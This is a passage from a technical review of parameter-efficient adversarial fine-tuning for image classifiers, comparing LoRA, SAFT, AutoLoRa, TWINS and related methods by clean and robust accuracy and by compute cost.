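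DAC-LoRA makes the attacks stronger as training proceeds. After each attack step, it estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget, and stops the attack once the estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold starts high, so early attacks are weak, and falls to zero. DAC-LoRA also adds a loss term that keeps the features of clean and attacked images similar. It reached 81.98% clean and 44.45% robust accuracy on the cats and dogs, and 71.85% and 37.75% on the actions. Some of the gain may come from the extra loss term rather than the schedule. These results show that LoRA can give a standard backbone substantial robustness if training doesn't collapse.

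Hua and colleagues also found that pretraining on much more data did not replace robust pretraining. With adversarial LoRA on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 41.01% from a CLIP ViT, 47.68% from a standard ImageNet ViT and 56.28% from a robust one. With full fine-tuning on Caltech-256, the three backbones reached 5.29%, 25.91% and 36.68%, respectively.

CLIP's disadvantage may also come from the fixed attack strength. Ngnawé and colleagues fully fine-tuned both kinds of standard ViT on Caltech-256 at 4/255. With a fixed attack strength, CLIP reached 15.49% robust accuracy and the other ViT reached 41.64%. When they raised the strength gradually, CLIP rose to 46.64% and the other ViT barely changed, at 41.69%. CLIP was also more robust than the other ViT on aircraft and cars with this schedule. They didn't test small parameter updates, so an obvious next experiment is to use a gradual schedule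 with LoRA on these ViT and Swin backbones.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* gives broader evidence that the backbone matters most when fine-tuning can change the model only slightly. It compares 40 backbones and averages results over several kinds of attack and image corruption. Robust pretraining clearly did best when only the head was trained, for 50 epochs, or when the whole network was trained for 5. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, ordinary supervised pretraining did best. Only five of the backbones were robust, and the study didn't include LoRA or adapters, but the pattern agrees with Hua and colleagues' results.

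### Which small update works best on a robust backbone

Hua and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned their robust Swin on five datasets, with a randomly initialized head each time. The table gives average accuracy. AutoAttack uses a perturbation limit of 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on the others. The last column gives the average without Stanford Dogs, calculated from their individual results.

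| Method | Clean | PGD-10 at 8/255 | AutoAttack | PGD-10 without Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias tuning | 79.07% | 43.74% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| Visual prompts | 78.13% | 43.12% | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Adapter | 77.94% | 42.43% | 51.1% | 42.5% |
| LoRA | 77.68% | 42.17% | 50.6% | 42.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 76.28% | 40.04% | 48.3% | 43.9% |
| Linear probing | 79.01% | 37.45% | 44.9% | 35.4% |

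All four small updates gave more robust models on average than full fine-tuning. Bias tuning did best, beating full fine-tuning by 3.7 points under PGD-10, although it trains only about a thousandth of the network. The four small updates differed from each other by less than 2 points, which could easily come from chance or from the choice of learning rate.

Almost all of the small updates' advantage over full fine-tuning comes from Stanford Dogs, where full fine-tuning reached only 24.79% robust accuracy and the small updates reached 39% to 43%. On the other four datasets, full fine-tuning was about as robust as bias tuning, and its clean accuracy was 2 points higher on average. It was also more robust than every small update on those four under AutoAttack.

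Starting from a better head also changes the ranking of the methods. When Hua and colleagues started from RoLI's adversarially trained head, full fine-tuning averaged 46.25% accuracy under PGD-10, LoRA 44.37% and bias tuning 44.20%. On this Swin, small updates therefore seem to help mainly by limiting the damage from a random head, a benefit that mostly disappears if the developer trains the head first.

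On the robust ViT, by contrast, LoRA with random heads was more robust than full fine-tuning by 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on Caltech-256. The other small updates also beat full fine-tuning on both datasets. The best choice thus depends on the architecture as well as the dataset.

Small updates also don't prevent robust overfitting, so developers still need to choose checkpoints by robust accuracy. Hua and colleagues saw this overfitting when they trained adapters on Stanford Dogs with a randomly initialized head.

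### How robustness changes during clean fine-tuning

The results above describe finished models, but Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, attacked each network repeatedly during clean fine-tuning, at first as often as every 50 training steps. They used a standard ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,800 classes, and attacked it using PGD-15 with a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

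Robust accuracy rose and then fell during fine-tuning. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps, while robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400 and fell to about 10% by the end. Robust accuracy fell slightly more slowly with LoRA and adapters than with full fine-tuning or bias tuning.

The head starts out random, so the network at first gets most images wrong even without an attack. Robust accuracy can therefore rise early on simply because the network gets more images right, even if clean training isn't making the features more stable. Li and colleagues attribute the later fall to fragile features that help the network classify the last difficult images. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy will usually miss the most robust one.

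To compare seven methods, Li and colleagues plotted the clean and robust accuracy of every checkpoint. They kept only the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both measures, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means better trade-offs between the two. The methods include Compacter, an adapter that builds its matrices from smaller ones, and IA3, which learns factors that rescale the activations. Both train about 0.07% of the network.

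| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias tuning | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| IA3 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Adapter | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

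Li and colleagues conclude that bias tuning suits simple tasks, while Compacter suits more complex ones because it changes the information around the attention layers. Their results support the claim about bias tuning better than the one about Compacter. Bias tuning was clearly ahead on both CIFAR datasets, but Compacter led by only 0.01 on each of the other three. They also report that Compacter was 57.5% above average on Caltech-256 and 24% above average on Stanford Dogs, but according to the areas in the table, the two percentages should be swapped.

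They also offer a simple mathematical model of why training more parameters might reduce robustness. A linear classifier adds up *d* weakly informative features with equal weights, and fine-tuning doubles *k* of those weights. They calculate that 99% accuracy requires a feature strength of at least 2.33/√(*k* + *d*), so training more weights allows the classifier to rely on weaker, more fragile features. But the calculation treats each doubled feature as two independent ones. Doubling every weight can't change a linear classifier's decision, so full fine-tuning (*k* = *d*) would require the same feature strength as no fine-tuning. The model therefore adds little support to the experimental results, which don't depend on it.

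The ranking probably doesn't carry over to robust backbones. Linear probing had the smallest area on three of the five datasets, but it preserved far more of the Swin's robustness than any other method in Hua and colleagues' clean fine-tuning. A frozen standard backbone has little robustness to preserve. Li and colleagues leave adversarially trained models to future work, so it is still unclear whether a robust backbone shows the same rise and fall.

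### Sparse adversarial fine-tuning

LoRA restricts the update to a few directions in each weight matrix. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, instead select individual weights of the original network. Their method, SAFT (sparse adversarial fine-tuning), has three steps:

1. Run one epoch of adversarial training and record the average size of the gradient for each weight, called its saliency.
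2. Select the 5% of weights with the highest saliency. In transformers, the search covers only the attention and feed-forward matrices.
3. Continue adversarial fine-tuning, but update only the selected weights.

For weight θ<sub>*i*</sub>, the saliency is

$$s_i=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,|\nabla_{\theta_i}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)|\,\big]$$

where δ is the perturbation that PGD finds. The method then builds a mask *m* with a 1 for each selected weight and a 0 for every other weight, and multiplies the gradient by it. With learning rate η, each training step is

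$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\big(m\odot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, the top 5% of a ViT-B's weights accounted for 67.7% of the total saliency, so Wang and colleagues expected a sparse update to be enough. RiFT instead trains the least sensitive layer, because it uses clean images and is meant to avoid disturbing robustness.

The table compares SAFT with full fine-tuning and a rank-32 LoRA. All three use adversarial training at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget.

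| Network and dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.04% / 41.16% | 79.51% / 38.63% | 82.55% / 41.61% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.09% / 40.53% | 75.57% / 34.97% | 78.13% / 38.47% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 72.00% / 35.92% | 67.29% / 29.85% | 67.37% / 33.20% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 64.14% / 22.58% | 60.78% / 19.76% | 62.60% / 21.80% |
| ViT-B, Tiny-ImageNet | 58.82% / 14.92% | 55.53% / 4.89% | 54.40% / 14.34% |

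SAFT was 2.0 to 3.5 points more robust than LoRA on the CIFAR datasets and 9.5 points more robust on Tiny-ImageNet. It was more robust than full fine-tuning only for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, by less than half a point, and was 0.6 to 2.7 points less robust elsewhere. Its clean accuracy was always 1.5 to 5.0 points lower than with full fine-tuning. Selecting 1% of the weights instead of 5% worked almost as well, with 40.82% robust accuracy for ViT-B on CIFAR-10.

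Wang and colleagues suggest that LoRA collapsed on Tiny-ImageNet because a low-rank update is inadequate when the new task is far from the pretraining data. Tiny-ImageNet fits this explanation poorly, because its images come from ImageNet, on which the backbone was pretrained. The learning rate may be a better explanation. Wang and colleagues give a single starting rate of 0.04 for their experiments, which could have put LoRA at a disadvantage. When Hua and colleagues searched for the best rate separately for each method, LoRA needed one 2 to 100 times as high as full fine-tuning did. A LoRA variant called DoRA, which adjusts the length and direction of the weights separately, closed more than half of the gap between LoRA and SAFT on CIFAR-10.

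The choice of weights made a large difference in SAFT. On CIFAR-10, SAFT reached 44.41% robust accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 25.36% when training the weights with the largest gradients on clean images and 11.92% when training a random 5% of the weights. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the selected weights are specific to robustness. But both alternatives also reached only 52% to 54% clean accuracy, compared with 82.55% for SAFT, so they had largely failed to learn the task. The selection also changes during training. By the tenth epoch, a new search would have picked only 56% of the same weights.

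### Why LoRA did worse in the SAFT experiments

LoRA beat full fine-tuning in Hua and colleagues' averages but lost to it every time in Wang and colleagues' SAFT experiments. The difference in backbones is an obvious possible explanation. Wang and colleagues used ordinary ImageNet models, all of which had 0.00% robust accuracy before adversarial fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues' averages come from robust backbones, but they also tested standard ones, so this explanation can be checked directly. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under PGD-20 for Wang and colleagues and PGD-10 for Hua and colleagues.

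| Experiment | Backbone | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ViT-B | Standard | 43.60% | 41.58% | −2.0 |
| Hua and colleagues, ViT-B | Standard | 50.45% | 47.68% | −2.8 |
| Hua and colleagues, ViT-B | Robust | 51.62% | 56.28% | +4.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, Swin-B | Standard | 39.03% | 33.38% | −5.7 |
| Hua and colleagues, Swin-B | Standard | 51.79% | 47.67% | −4.1 |
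| Hua and colleagues, Swin-B | Robust | 59.12% | 56.88% | −2.2 |

For ViT-B, the backbone explains the disagreement well. Both groups found LoRA 2 to 3 points behind full fine-tuning on a standard backbone, and LoRA led only on a robust one. For Swin-B, a robust backbone only cut LoRA's deficit by about half. LoRA's lead in the Swin averages comes from Stanford Dogs and, to a lesser extent, Caltech-256, where the random head hurt full fine-tuning most.

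The number of trained parameters can't be the reason, because Wang and colleagues' LoRA trains 4.7 million parameters in ViT-B, about eight times as many as Hua and colleagues' version. Other differences could still matter, including image size. Hua and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR images, while Wang and colleagues kept them at 32×32. But these differences affect the two groups' absolute scores more than the comparison between Hua and colleagues' own standard and robust backbones.

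SAFT's advantage over LoRA may not hold on a robust backbone, where LoRA has less to repair. Wang and colleagues didn't test a robust backbone. Hua and colleagues' 2023 comparison is still the main evidence on how small updates behave with robust image backbones. Running SAFT and a well-tuned LoRA from the same robust ViT would test this directly.

### What small updates save

The clearest benefit is reduced storage. A full copy of ViT-B takes about 340 MB at four bytes per parameter. With Hua and colleagues' settings, the LoRA matrices for one task take about 2.4 MB, and each task also needs a small head. A developer with 20 tasks can keep one robust backbone and 20 small files instead of 20 complete networks. SAFT's files are larger because they store about 3 million changed weights and the position of each.

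Small updates also need less optimiser memory. The Adam optimiser stores two extra values per trained parameter, about 0.63 GiB for full fine-tuning of ViT-B and less than 5 MB for this LoRA. Total memory falls by a smaller proportion because the activations for each batch also take up memory. Wang and colleagues measured memory and time for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, using an optimiser that stores one extra value per parameter.

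| Method | Peak memory | Time per training step | Time for 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.55 GiB | 1.12 seconds | 4.86 hours |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 6.13 GiB | 1.63 seconds | 7.08 hours |
| SAFT | 5.58 GiB | 1.11 seconds | 4.84 hours |

SAFT reduced peak memory by 15% but took as long as full fine-tuning, and its initial search adds another epoch. Every attack step still has to pass through the whole network, as in adversarial linear probing, no matter how few weights the training step updates.

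LoRA was 46% slower than full fine-tuning, probably because every attack step also had to pass through the added matrices. Adding *BA* to *W*<sub>0</sub> before each attack may avoid most of the slowdown, since the weights don't change while the attack runs.

Saving more time requires a faster attack. The adversarial LoRA algorithm that Ghiasvand and colleagues analyse keeps one perturbation and improves it by a single step before each weight update, instead of running a new multi-step attack. They prove that training approaches a point where the worst-case loss stops changing, but the proof assumes that the attack always has a single best solution that gradient steps can find efficiently. Neural networks don't generally satisfy that assumption, so a developer who uses such a shortcut still has to test the finished model with a full-strength attack.

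## Separating the clean and adversarial objectives

AutoLoRa, the method of Xu and colleagues, also adds low-rank matrices to a robust backbone, but training updates every backbone weight too, so it isn't parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The clean loss updates only the low-rank matrices, so the backbone learns only from attacked images. The developer discards the matrices after training. AutoLoRa separates the clean and adversarial losses because their gradients often point in conflicting directions in a shared backbone.

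### How gradients conflict

The baseline, which Xu and colleagues call vanilla robust fine-tuning, applies the TRADES loss to the new task:

$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(h(x),\,y\big)+\beta\,L_{\text{KL}}\big(h(\tilde{x}),\,h(x)\big)$$

Here *h* is the whole classifier and *x̃* is the attacked version of image *x*. The clean objective, *L*<sub>CE</sub>, is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The adversarial objective, *L*<sub>KL</sub>, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart the predicted class probabilities are for *x* and *x̃*.

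Each objective has its own gradient with respect to the backbone's weights. The cosine similarity of the two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a network has two weights, a clean gradient of (3, 2) and an adversarial gradient of (−3, 2). The cosine similarity is −5/13, or about −0.38. The gradients sum to (0, 4), so the first weight doesn't move, although either loss alone would change it more than the second weight. If the adversarial gradient were (−3, −2), the sum would be zero and neither weight would move. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this extreme case to motivate a related method.

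Partial conflict between the clean and adversarial gradients is sometimes harmless. If they are (3, 2) and (−3, 2), their sum is (0, 4), which has a positive dot product with each, so a small descent step based on the sum lowers both losses. If the adversarial gradient is three times as long, at (−9, 6), the sum becomes (−6, 8). Its dot product with the clean gradient is −2, so the step slightly raises the clean loss.

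On DTD, a dataset of texture photographs, the measured similarity stayed between roughly −0.55 and −0.30 during fine-tuning for both the vanilla method and TWINS, which normalizes half of each batch with frozen statistics. Similarity was also negative on CIFAR-10 but crossed zero on CUB-200. TWINS had higher similarity and higher robust accuracy than the vanilla method, so Xu and colleagues conjectured that reducing the conflict further would improve robustness.

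### How AutoLoRa works

1. Start with a robust backbone θ<sub>1</sub>, a random head θ<sub>2</sub>, and a LoRA branch made of matrices *A* and *B*. As in ordinary LoRA, *B* starts at zero.
2. For each batch, attack the backbone and head with PGD-10 at 8/255.
3. Pass the clean images through the backbone with *BA* added to its weights. The clean loss trains the branch and the head, but its gradient doesn't reach the backbone.
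4. Pass the attacked images through the backbone without the branch. Train the backbone to predict both the correct labels and the branch's soft labels, meaning the class probabilities that the branch gives for the clean versions.
5. After training, discard the branch and classify new images with the backbone and head.

The loss for one image is

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{CE}}\big(h_{\bar\theta_1+BA,\,\theta_2}(x),y\big)+(1-\lambda_1)L_{\text{CE}}\big(h_{\theta_1,\theta_2}(\tilde{x}),y\big)+\lambda_2 L_{\text{KL}}\big(h_{\theta_1,\theta_2}(\tilde{x}),\,h_{\bar\theta_1+BA,\,\theta_2}(x)\big)$$

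The terms are, in order, the clean classification loss, the adversarial classification loss and a distillation loss. The bar over θ<sub>1</sub> means training treats the backbone's current weights as constants when computing that gradient. The distillation loss indirectly passes what the branch learns from clean images to the backbone, which should limit the drop in clean accuracy.

The separation is incomplete because both passes use the same head, where clean and adversarial gradients can still conflict. As written, the distillation loss also sends a gradient into the branch, which moves the branch's predictions towards the backbone's predictions for attacked images.

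### The automatic schedules

At the start of each epoch, AutoLoRa sets both loss weights from *S*, the branch's accuracy on the clean training images:

$$\lambda_1=1-S^{\alpha},\qquad \lambda_2=6\,S^{\alpha}$$

The default for α is 1. When the branch gets 30% of the images right, the clean loss has a weight of 0.7, the adversarial classification loss 0.3 and the distillation loss 1.8. At 90%, the weights are 0.1, 0.9 and 5.4.

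As a side effect, this schedule resembles training the head first. With a random head on CIFAR-100, *S* is about 1%, so in the first epoch the two losses that reach the backbone have weights of about 0.01 and 0.06. The head and branch learn from clean images while the backbone barely changes.

The learning rate follows a rule based on Auto-PGD's step-size rule. It starts at 0.01, and every four epochs the developer checks robust accuracy on 5% of the training images, held out for validation. The rate halves if robust accuracy has not been rising consistently, or if neither the rate nor the best robust accuracy has changed since the previous check. After each halving, training resumes from the most robust checkpoint so far. Training stops after 60 epochs, or earlier if the rate falls below 0.00001. The printed formula for the first condition doesn't match this description. It halves the rate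 when accuracy fell in only a few epochs, so steady improvement would trigger a halving.

### Results on six datasets

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two robust ResNets pretrained at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. TWINS here uses the TRADES loss.

| Network and dataset | Vanilla | TWINS | AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.51% / 47.52% | 85.27% / 47.89% | 84.20% / 48.95% |
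| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 58.55% / 24.07% | 63.03% / 25.45% | 62.10% / 27.48% |
| ResNet-18, DTD | 47.86% / 20.37% | 49.07% / 20.87% | 48.72% / 21.91% |
| ResNet-18, Stanford Dogs | 47.23% / 8.14% | 48.73% / 9.35% | 48.57% / 10.75% |
| ResNet-18, CUB-200 | 47.88% / 15.66% | 51.62% / 15.95% | 51.00% / 16.62% |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 61.85% / 38.17% | 65.22% / 38.23% | 64.16% / 39.00% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 86.33% / 51.67% | 86.50% / 51.73% | 86.93% / 52.00% |
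| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 63.25% / 28.26% | 65.52% / 28.37% | 66.20% / 29.50% |
| ResNet-50, DTD | 52.99% / 23.35% | 54.22% / 23.88% | 53.35% / 25.59% |
| ResNet-50, Stanford Dogs | 62.68% / 12.73% | 63.64% / 14.41% | 62.33% / 17.44% |
| ResNet-50, CUB-200 | 57.27% / 23.09% | 63.58% / 23.71% | 62.78% / 24.40% |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-256 | 66.78% / 42.17% | 69.41% / 42.27% | 69.85% / 42.63% |

AutoLoRa was the most robust method in all 12 comparisons. On average it beat the vanilla method by about 1.8 points of robust accuracy and 2.2 points of clean accuracy. Compared with TWINS, it gained 1.2 points of robust accuracy and lost about half a point of clean accuracy.

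The consistency of these gains is more convincing than the significance tests, which use three runs per method. With the ResNet-50 on Caltech-256, AutoLoRa beat TWINS under PGD-10 by 0.03 points, or one test image out of 3,549, and the reported p-value was 0.04. If the table shows averages, a p-value that low would require each method's runs to classify almost the same number of images correctly.

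AutoLoRa also raised the PGD-10 accuracy of four ImageNet-pretrained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 by 0.5 to 0.8 points over the vanilla method. TWINS had greatly improved the standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and AutoLoRa beat that result by about 1 point, with 27.21% accuracy under PGD-10.

### Which parts matter, and what they cost

The branch made training much less sensitive to the learning rate. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with the automatic learning-rate rule switched off.

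| Method | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 24.07% | 20.96% | 18.29% |
| TWINS | 23.51% | 25.45% | 1.00% |
| AutoLoRa | 27.51% | 27.21% | 27.33% |

With the automatic rule, AutoLoRa reached 27.48%, so the rule didn't help here. It also lowered TWINS's PGD-10 accuracy by 0.04 to 1.31 points on four datasets. AutoLoRa's advantage must therefore come from the branch, the new loss or the schedule for the loss weights.

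The default settings are reasonable but not always the best. Setting α to 0.5 instead of 1 raised PGD-10 accuracy from 32.71% to 33.57% on CIFAR-100 and left it almost unchanged on CIFAR-10. With α = 5, which keeps more weight on the clean loss, PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 20.21%.

The branch's rank had a smaller effect. At the default rank of 8, the branch adds 4.87% to the number of trained parameters. Rank 2 adds 1.30% and was 0.6 to 1.9 points less robust on four datasets, while rank 16 adds 9.62% and gave no further gain.

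Xu and colleagues don't report training times, but these can be estimated from the algorithm. Each step takes 12 passes per image (ten for the attack, one for the clean image and one for the attacked image), the same number as the vanilla method. Attacking the validation images after every epoch adds about half a pass per training image. AutoLoRa saves time mainly in tuning, since a developer can run it once with its default settings instead of searching for a learning rate on each dataset.

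### How much of the difference from TWINS comes from the loss

Hua and colleagues quote averages over five datasets of 69.62% clean accuracy and 39.32% accuracy under PGD-10 for AutoLoRa, and 74.38% and 36.41% for TWINS. Compared with TWINS, AutoLoRa seems to lose almost 5 points of clean accuracy and gain about 3 points of robustness.

However, the quoted TWINS results use ordinary adversarial training, whereas AutoLoRa's loss is closer to TRADES. Liu and colleagues also ran TWINS with TRADES, and Xu and colleagues reran that version. The averages below cover the same five datasets, and all use a robust ResNet-50.

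| Method and source | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWINS, ordinary adversarial training (Liu and colleagues) | 74.38% | 36.41% | 31.39% |
| TWINS, TRADES (Liu and colleagues) | 69.15% | 36.81% | 31.56% |
| TWINS, TRADES (Xu and colleagues) | 69.73% | 38.59% | 32.10% |
| AutoLoRa (Xu and colleagues) | 69.62% | 39.32% | 33.19% |

Changing the loss accounts for the whole drop in clean accuracy. AutoLoRa has almost the same clean accuracy as the rerun of TWINS with TRADES, and leads it by 0.7 points under PGD-10 and 1.1 points under AutoAttack. The two sets of TRADES results for TWINS differ by 1.8 points under PGD-10, more than AutoLoRa's lead. Part of that difference is probably because checkpoints in the rerun were chosen by their PGD-10 accuracy on the test set.

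### Whether the conflict causes the lower robustness

Low gradient similarity and low robustness occur together in the vanilla method, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. AutoLoRa keeps the clean gradient out of the backbone, but it also adds a classification loss on attacked images, takes its soft labels from a separate branch, and gives the head time to learn before the backbone changes much. Xu and colleagues didn't test these changes separately.

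The reported similarity rises above 0.5 with AutoLoRa, but this figure compares different losses from those used for the other methods. For the other methods, it compares the clean loss with the KL term. For AutoLoRa, it compares the adversarial classification loss with the distillation loss, both of which train the backbone to classify the same attacked image. That pair would be expected to have high similarity whether or not the original conflict did any harm.

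The negative similarity in the vanilla method may also come partly from the way TRADES divides its loss. The KL term measures the gap between predictions on clean and attacked images, and a classifier can close that gap by becoming less confident on clean images, which raises the clean loss. In the earlier example, suppose (3, 2) is the gradient of the clean loss and (−3, 2) is the gradient of the extra loss caused by the attack. The gradient of the total loss on the attacked image is then (0, 4), and its cosine similarity with the clean gradient is +0.55. Learning to classify clean images can therefore be largely compatible with learning to classify attacked ones, even when the two TRADES terms conflict.

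Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) provide a better test in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, though they trained networks from scratch. Their loss combines classification of clean and attacked images with a penalty on the distance between the features of each image's clean and attacked versions. A stop-gradient fixes the clean features as the target, so the penalty can't pull them towards the attacked features. As a separate change, they gave clean and attacked images their own batch-normalization layers. Each table cell shows the similarity between the classification and penalty gradients, followed by AutoAttack accuracy.

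| Dataset and network | Neither change | Stop-gradient | Separate normalization | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.06 / 46.50% | 0.68 / 45.21% | 0.14 / 47.96% | 0.59 / 49.30% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 0.03 / 41.17% | 0.31 / 42.04% | 0.01 / 47.31% | 0.23 / 47.98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.00 / 19.66% | 0.58 / 20.15% | −0.03 / 22.45% | 0.40 / 22.25% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | −0.01 / 20.72% | 0.38 / 19.76% | 0.00 / 24.32% | 0.22 / 24.46% |

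The stop-gradient alone greatly increased similarity, but it raised robust accuracy in only two of the four cases. Separate normalization barely changed similarity but raised robust accuracy in all four, by 1.5 to 6.1 points. Adding the stop-gradient to separate normalization mainly improved clean accuracy, by 1.1 to 5.2 points. Low similarity is therefore a poor predictor of robustness here. However, the stop-gradient also weakens the penalty, which could hide some benefit from reducing the conflict.

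Some evidence points the other way. In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the weight of the clean gradient while training a network on CIFAR-10 from scratch. They combined it with two adversarial gradients, one computed after also perturbing the network's parameters, and kept the sum of the three gradients' weights at 1. Lowering the clean weight from 0.1 to 0 raised PGD-20 accuracy from 55.53% to 56.44%, and a weight of −0.2 raised it to 57.40%. Clean accuracy fell from 84.91% to 81.17%.

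This suggests that the clean gradient competes with robustness, but the adversarial gradients also gained weight as the clean gradient's weight fell. The improvement may also be specific to PGD. When Ye and colleagues let the weights move further from equal shares, which made the clean weight more negative, PGD-20 accuracy rose from 56.51% to 59.23%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell from 51.25% to 49.96%.

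A direct test would restore the clean gradient to AutoLoRa's backbone and keep the branch, soft labels and schedules unchanged. The separation would be responsible for the gain if robust accuracy fell to the vanilla level, and the other changes would be responsible if it stayed the same.

Another option is to alter the gradients in vanilla fine-tuning. Xue and colleagues add enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to reach a chosen cosine similarity, and they report a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. But this also gives the clean loss more influence, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from reducing the conflict between the gradients. A more controlled experiment would remove only the opposing part of each gradient, restore the combined update to its original length, and compare the result with a run that only reweights the two losses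 by the same average amount. Both experiments would need several runs from the same robust backbone and a final test with AutoAttack.

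## Comparing the methods on accuracy, robustness and compute

Few papers run more than two or three of these methods on the same robust backbone, so no single set of scores covers them all. Their requirements and compute needs are easier to compare. In the table, clean accuracy is the change in percentage points from the baseline named in the cell, measured on CIFAR-10 for every method except the attack schedule, which uses Caltech-256. Compute is the number of combined forward and backward passes per training image over 60 epochs, with PGD-10 wherever training includes attacks.

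| Method | Needs besides clean new images | Weights trained | Clean accuracy | Compute and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean linear probing | Nothing | Head | −8.3 (clean full fine-tuning) | 1 forward pass with stored features; least memory |
| Retraining the last layers | Nothing | Last layers, head | −6.8 (clean full fine-tuning) | Under 60; less memory than full fine-tuning |
| Keeping old batch-normalization values | Nothing | Last layers, head | −0.3 (same layers, values not kept) | No extra cost |
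| Feature penalty | Nothing | All except batch normalization | −9.7 (near-zero penalty) | About 60; stored features |
| CARTL | Control of source training | Last layers, head | +0.9 (plain retraining of the same blocks) | Under 60, after special source training |
| RiFT | Source images; attacks for scoring and testing | One layer | +2.0 (original robust network) | About 150, including layer scores |
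| Adversarial full fine-tuning | Attacks | All | −5.6 (clean full fine-tuning) | 660 |
| Adversarial linear probing | Attacks | Head | −8.9 (adversarial full fine-tuning) | Slightly under 660; less memory |
| Joint training | Attacks, source images | All | No gain (adversarial full fine-tuning) | About 1,320 with equal numbers of source and new images |
| TWINS | Attacks | All | +1.5 (adversarial full fine-tuning) | 660; negligible extra memory |
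| RoLI | Attacks | Head, then all | +1.2 (random head) | 1,320 |
| Gradual attack schedule | Attacks | All | +2.7 (fixed attack) | About 520 |
| LoRA | Attacks | Low-rank matrices, head | −3.0 (adversarial full fine-tuning) | 660; 6% less peak memory |
| SAFT | Attacks | Up to 5% of weights | −2.5 (adversarial full fine-tuning) | About 670; 15% less peak memory |
| AutoLoRa | Attacks | All, plus a temporary branch | +0.6 (TRADES fine-tuning) | About 750; about 5% more trained parameters |

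The clean-accuracy figures for linear probing, adversarial full fine-tuning, LoRA and RoLI come from Hua et al.'s Swin experiments. Those for CARTL and batch normalization are from Chen et al., the one for the feature penalty is from Shafahi et al., those for TWINS and joint training are from Liu et al., and those for SAFT and the two memory savings are from Wang et al. The figure for retraining the last layers is from Davchev et al., and the other three are from the papers that introduced the methods. A network with a change of +1.5 from one baseline isn't necessarily more accurate than a network with a change of +1.2 from another.

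Compute depends much more on whether a method trains on attacks than on which of those methods is used. Most methods that train on attacks take between 500 and 750 passes per image. Peak memory also varies little in the available measurements.

### Compute for 50,000 images and 60 epochs

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for 60 epochs. With the same data and number of epochs, clean linear probing with stored features would need 50,000 forward passes through the backbone. For a ResNet-50, the stored features would take up about 410 MB (2,048 per image, at four bytes each). Training the head on them for 60 epochs would add very little computation.

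Clean full fine-tuning changes the backbone at every step, so it can't reuse stored features. It needs 60 forward and backward passes per image, or 3 million in total. PGD-10 adds ten passes to each update, so adversarial fine-tuning needs 11 × 60 = 660 passes per image, or 33 million in total.

A PGD-10 training step needs 11 times as many forward-backward passes as a clean step, but the training time should rise less. A full pass has three parts that take roughly equal time: the forward computation, the gradient for the activations and the gradient for the weights. An attack step changes only the pixels, so efficient code can skip the weight gradient. A PGD-10 training step then has 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 parts, compared with 3 for a clean step, so it takes about 7.7 times as long.

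Zhao and Bagchi's timings on Caltech-256 fit this estimate. With PGD-7, the estimate predicts that adversarial full fine-tuning takes 5.7 times as long as clean full fine-tuning, and that adversarial linear probing takes 5.0 times as long as clean full fine-tuning. They measured ratios of 6.0 and 5.3.

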